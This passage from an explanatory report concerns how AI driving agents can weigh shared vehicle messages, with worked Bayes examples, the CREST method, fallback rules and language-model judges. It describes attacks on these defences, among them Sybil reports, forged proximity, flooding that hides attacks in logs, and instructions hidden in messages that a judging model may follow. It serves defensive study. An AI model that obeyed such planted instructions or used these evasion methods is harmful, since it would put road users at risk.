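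The record should also separate conflicting evidence from missing evidence. A probability of 50% can mean that good sources disagree or that hardly anyone has reported anything. Subjective logic, an extension of probability theory, distinguishes these cases by giving each statement a degree of belief, a degree of uncertainty and a base rate, which is how common such events are. The probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. If an unknown sender's report of a closure gives a belief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.9, and the base rate is 0.01, the probability is about 11%. The high uncertainty means that more evidence could easily change this estimate. *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019) applied this method to data from roadside units and tested it in a real-world experiment.

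A stronger form of provenance attaches a mathematical proof to shared data. In an example from *Hermes Seal* (2026), a car detects a stop sign on a winding road, but vegetation hides the sign from the car behind. The second car verifies a zero-knowledge proof that the first car's software produced the detection in the agreed way. It can do this without receiving any of the first car's sensor data. The proof covers only the calculation, so if the first car's camera photographed a fake sign, correct software could still detect it and produce a valid proof.

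Satellite signals can also carry proof of origin, and Europe's Galileo system already offers it. However, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* notes that the vast majority of autonomous vehicles in use have older receivers that cannot check this proof.

### Independent reports

The 17% in the example comes from Bayes' rule, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 1% of similar roads are closed at any time, so the odds of a closure start at 1 to 99. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if the road is closed than if it is open. A report that is 20 times more likely if the road is closed therefore raises the odds to 20 to 99, or about 17%.

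| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of a closure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One report | 20 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two independent reports | 20 × 20 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Two reports from one attacker | 20 × 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| Two reports that partly share a source | 20 × 2 | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| One report, but a camera shows traffic driving through | 20 × 0.1 | 2 to 99 | 2% |

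A second report from the same attacker adds no evidence, because someone who invents a closure can just as easily report it twice. Ten such reports would still leave the probability at 17%, so the independence of the reports matters more than their number.

In practice, many sources are partly independent. Two traffic services may have their own observers but also buy data from the same supplier. Suppose that after the first service reports a closure, the second also reports it 60% of the time if the closure is real and 30% of the time if it is not. The second report then only doubles the odds that the closure is real.

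The multiplier of 20 also assumes that false reports are rare. It would be correct if 80% of real closures and 4% of open roads produced a report. If an attacker raised the 4% to 40% at one junction, the multiplier there would drop to 2, and the probability of a closure after a single report would be only 2%. A car that had not detected the attack would still use 20 and calculate 17%.

To judge whether reports are independent, the car has to know who first observed the event, and a Sybil attack hides this. The car's own sensors are the safest source of confirmation when the reported location is in view. Eslami and Yu also recommend checking reports against earlier observations and maps, but a map that gets its road closures from the traffic service that sent the report would only repeat it.

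### Waiting for more evidence

*From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) tests a method called CREST, which lets a car wait when reports of a hazard are weak or contradictory. The car weights each report by multiplying three values between 0 and 1: the sender's trust score, the sender's closeness to the event and the report's freshness. For example, values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 give a weight of about 0.34.

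If this is the only report, the balance in favour of the hazard is 0.34. That is above the threshold of 0.10, so the car accepts the report. Suppose another sender reports a clear road with a weight of 0.30. The support for the hazard falls to 0.34 × 0.70, or about 0.24, and the support for a clear road is 0.30 × 0.66, or about 0.20. The difference of 0.04 is below the threshold, so the car waits.

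The simulations covered 14 kinds of attack in city traffic, with attackers making up 10% to 40% of the vehicles. CREST decided wrongly in 5.1% of cases, compared with 16.2% and 10.6% for two older methods. These figures leave out the 5.7% of cases in which the car was still unsure when it reached the event. If unsure cars kept to their route, CREST missed 14.2% of real hazards, slightly more than the 13.5% missed by the better of the older methods. If they acted on their best guess, CREST missed 10.0% and caused fewer unnecessary detours than either older method. Waiting helped because more reports arrived before the car had to choose.

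A report can change the balance by no more than its weight, which limits the influence of senders with low trust scores. But with a threshold of 0.10, a single report from a moderately trusted sender is enough for a decision, so CREST would have accepted many reports that the closure example treats as unconfirmed. The simulations also excluded Sybil attacks and gave every vehicle one lasting identity. Real vehicles change pseudonyms, which makes it harder to build a trust score for each one.

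Attackers can also exploit CREST's use of position by falsely reporting that they are close to the event. In one such attack, involving a quarter of the vehicles, CREST missed 12.7% of hazards, while an older method that ignored position missed 11.6%. When cars had to decide early, passing reports from car to car reduced missed hazards from 12.0% to 9.1% but increased unnecessary detours from 9.5% to 13.4%, because false reports spread as well.

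### What an unconfirmed report may change

The agent should need stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if the report were false. *A Framework for Dynamic Trustworthiness Assessment in Cooperative and Automated Vehicles* (2025), a white paper from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, uses two measures for this. The Actual Trustworthiness Level is how far the available evidence supports relying on some data, and the Required Trustworthiness Level is how much trust the intended use needs. The method comes from the EU research project CONNECT. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, CONNECT compares the actual level with the required one while the system runs. The white paper includes a case study on automated emergency braking, according to CCAM, a European partnership for automated mobility.

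In slides from 2023, Bassi describes an application that helps cars at junctions and accepts only motion data that the car trusts. A nearby server rates each sender, partly from reports of misbehaviour, and the car combines this rating with its own misbehaviour detection.

A carmaker could apply a similar rule to the agent. An unconfirmed message could make the car point its sensors at a place, prepare another route or slow down slightly, but not brake hard, change lanes or leave the motorway. Even slowing slightly is useful. If a message reports a stopped vehicle around a bend, a car travelling at 25 metres per second might slow to 23 over two seconds. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, this cuts its braking distance from 39 to 33 metres. If the message is false, the driver behind only has to adjust to a 7 km/h drop in speed.

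The rule also needs to limit the total effect of unconfirmed reports, or a series of false messages could gradually slow the car almost to a stop. If these reports together could lower the speed by no more than 10%, a car that received the false roadworks notice at 90 km/h would continue at 81 km/h until its camera detected a sign or the roadworks.

The car should also keep unconfirmed reports out of long-term memory. It could store a notice only until it expires, and label anything the agent derives from it with the same source and expiry date. When the car deletes the notice, it could then also delete what the agent derived from it, such as a habit of driving slowly on that road.

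These restrictions make some warnings less useful. If a vehicle hidden behind a lorry brakes hard, a car that waits for its own sensors to detect the danger loses most of the benefit of the warning. A carmaker might therefore allow firmer braking for a few urgent message types, but that would give an insider a good reason to forge those messages.

### Falling back to simpler driving

If the car cannot resolve a contradiction, or its checks take too long, it can reduce what the agent is allowed to do. Eslami and Yu divide AI agents into six levels, from Level 0, which follows fixed rules without memory or planning, to Level 5, which sets its own goals. Level 1 interprets the situation and makes recommendations, and Level 3 adapts its objectives to conditions. Under threat, a car with a Level 3 agent could drop to Level 1 or hand over entirely to conventional driving software, though Eslami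 and Yu have not tested this.

An attacker may find it easier to trigger this fallback than to deceive the agent, because the false message doesn't have to be believable. If any contradiction triggers the fallback, an insider can create one by reporting a closure that conflicts with every other source. Jamming can trigger it by removing data, and flooding the radio channel can delay the checks. When Nikou and colleagues overloaded the network in their green-light experiment, the average decision time rose from 423 to 539 milliseconds, though the size of the increase is uncertain because they ran only seven trials under load. They note that an attacker could deny an emergency vehicle its green light by flooding the network, without forging any messages.

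Their system distinguishes three reasons for a refusal: tampering, stale evidence and a late decision. A car's agent could respond differently to each, for example by dropping a source that someone has tampered with but asking again if the data is merely old. With the age limit used in the experiment, however, evidence behind a late decision was always too old as well, and the system checked age first. It would therefore have recorded a refusal caused by flooding as stale evidence, hiding the attack from anyone reading the log.

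A car can't rely on missing messages alone to trigger a safe fallback. *LAST-V2X* (2026) explains that an application can detect some missing or delayed messages and switch to a fallback, but that a vehicle on a collision course may never have sent any. A car in fallback must therefore be able to detect other vehicles without V2X. In the SafeCoop simulations, cars that lost messages crashed more often than cars that never cooperated, which suggests that a car should ignore a failing source completely instead of relying on the messages that still arrive.

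An attacker gains less from triggering a fallback if it barely disrupts driving. For example, when reports of a closure conflict, the car can stop using roadside reports for route planning and continue at normal speed on its own sensors. It also needs a rule for when to start using the reports again. If it does so as soon as the conflict ends, an attacker can repeatedly switch the fallback on and off, but if it waits five minutes, one short burst of false messages keeps the fallback on for five minutes.

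### Language models as judges

Some researchers use a language model to judge whether an input looks suspicious. *WIP* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), a work-in-progress paper from the VehicleSec conference, introduced AutoSec-X, a test made up of 40 written road scenarios based on the US manual for traffic signs. Twenty follow the manual and twenty break it, for example with a stop sign on a highway where a car is travelling at 65 mph. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the scenarios and the researchers reviewed them. Nine other models then decided whether each scenario was consistent and explained why.

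| Model | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 | 92.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35 each | 87.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 8B | 33 each | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 50.0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the two smallest models were of little or no use. The paper's conclusion lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as the most accurate model, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored highest in the results. They differed by only two scenarios, too few to show which is better. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false alarms. If all three of Gemini 1.5 Flash's mistakes were on ordinary scenarios, its false-alarm rate would be 15%, far too high for a car that passes hundreds of signs a day.

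Some of the labels are doubtful. One scenario labelled suspicious describes a school-zone sign at night whose warning light is not flashing, which most drivers would consider normal. A more serious limitation is that every attack in the test breaks a traffic rule. The false notice of a temporary 40 km/h limit for roadworks breaks none, so good results on AutoSec-X do not show that a model would flag it. The researchers intended the method for analysing logs after a drive, and their hypothetical car has no detailed map to check signs against. All the models are old by late 2026. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes about traffic rules, but they would have no more evidence about the road.

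The 2026 satellite-spoofing detector based on a vision-language model has more information to use, because it also receives camera images and the car's motion data. Its developers drove a car around Tuscaloosa, Alabama, and then altered the recorded satellite positions. The models they tested had F1 scores of 23% to 32% before being trained for the task and 94% to 95% afterward. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* reports that the trained detector identified every false turn and every case of false movement while the car was stationary. When the reported position froze while the car kept moving, its accuracy was 88% to 93%.

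The detector runs its language model in only 14% of cases, which cuts computing time to 65 to 73 milliseconds per four seconds of driving. It decides when to run the model from the car's speed, turning rate and acceleration, so an attacker who falsified those signals might keep the model from running. The developers exclude attacks that make all the sources agree by also corrupting the camera or the car's own sensors.

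A judge that reads only the same scene summary as the agent cannot check that summary against other evidence. If it approves a well-written false closure as often as a real one, its approval leaves the probability at 17%, and adding a second or third such judge would not change this. SafeCoop's defence agents avoid part of the problem by comparing messages with the receiving car's own camera image. A judge that reads the message may also follow instructions hidden in it, so Guarded-V2X withholds the text from its final judges.

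Other checks examine the driving model's written explanation. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) concludes that such checks detect and weaken attacks but do not prevent them. These checks also require a model that writes out its reasoning. Both kinds of check are therefore more useful for making the car cautious than for authorizing it to act. A false alarm delays the car, but if a check wrongly approves a report, the agent may act on false information with more confidence.

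### Standards and regulation

The main rules for vehicle cybersecurity are older than reasoning agents. ISO/SAE 21434 is an international engineering standard, and UN Regulation 155 covers manufacturers' systems for managing cybersecurity. Eslami and Yu say the standard and the UN's vehicle rules do well at covering familiar targets such as internal networks and communication hardware. But they argue that both assume components behave predictably and provide no way to analyse failures that arise from an agent's memory, changing goals or misinterpretation of a message.

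Fernandez and colleagues emphasise a different part of the two documents, which covers keeping security logs, detecting anomalies and analysing incidents afterwards. Provenance records would help with all of these. But a manufacturer could keep detailed logs of a false closure message without making the agent check its source before leaving the motorway.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, comes closer to addressing the problem. The OWASP list that Eslami and Yu used in December 2025 has fifteen threats to AI agents, including false memories, forged identities, false messages between agents and untraceable decisions. It applies to agents of every kind, and they point out that it does not consider a vehicle's deadlines or what happens when an agent's output influences driving. Their comparison does not cover ISO/PAS 8800, which deals with the safety of AI in road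 vehicles, so it does not show whether that document would require a carmaker to check an agent's sources.

5GAA argues in its white paper that current approaches to security and safety do not address how far a car can trust the content of outside data. According to CCAM, the paper also identifies missing standards and proposes ways to harmonise how companies assess trust. Such agreement matters particularly for provenance, because one manufacturer's agent can make little use of a trust level calculated by another manufacturer's car unless both use the same scale.
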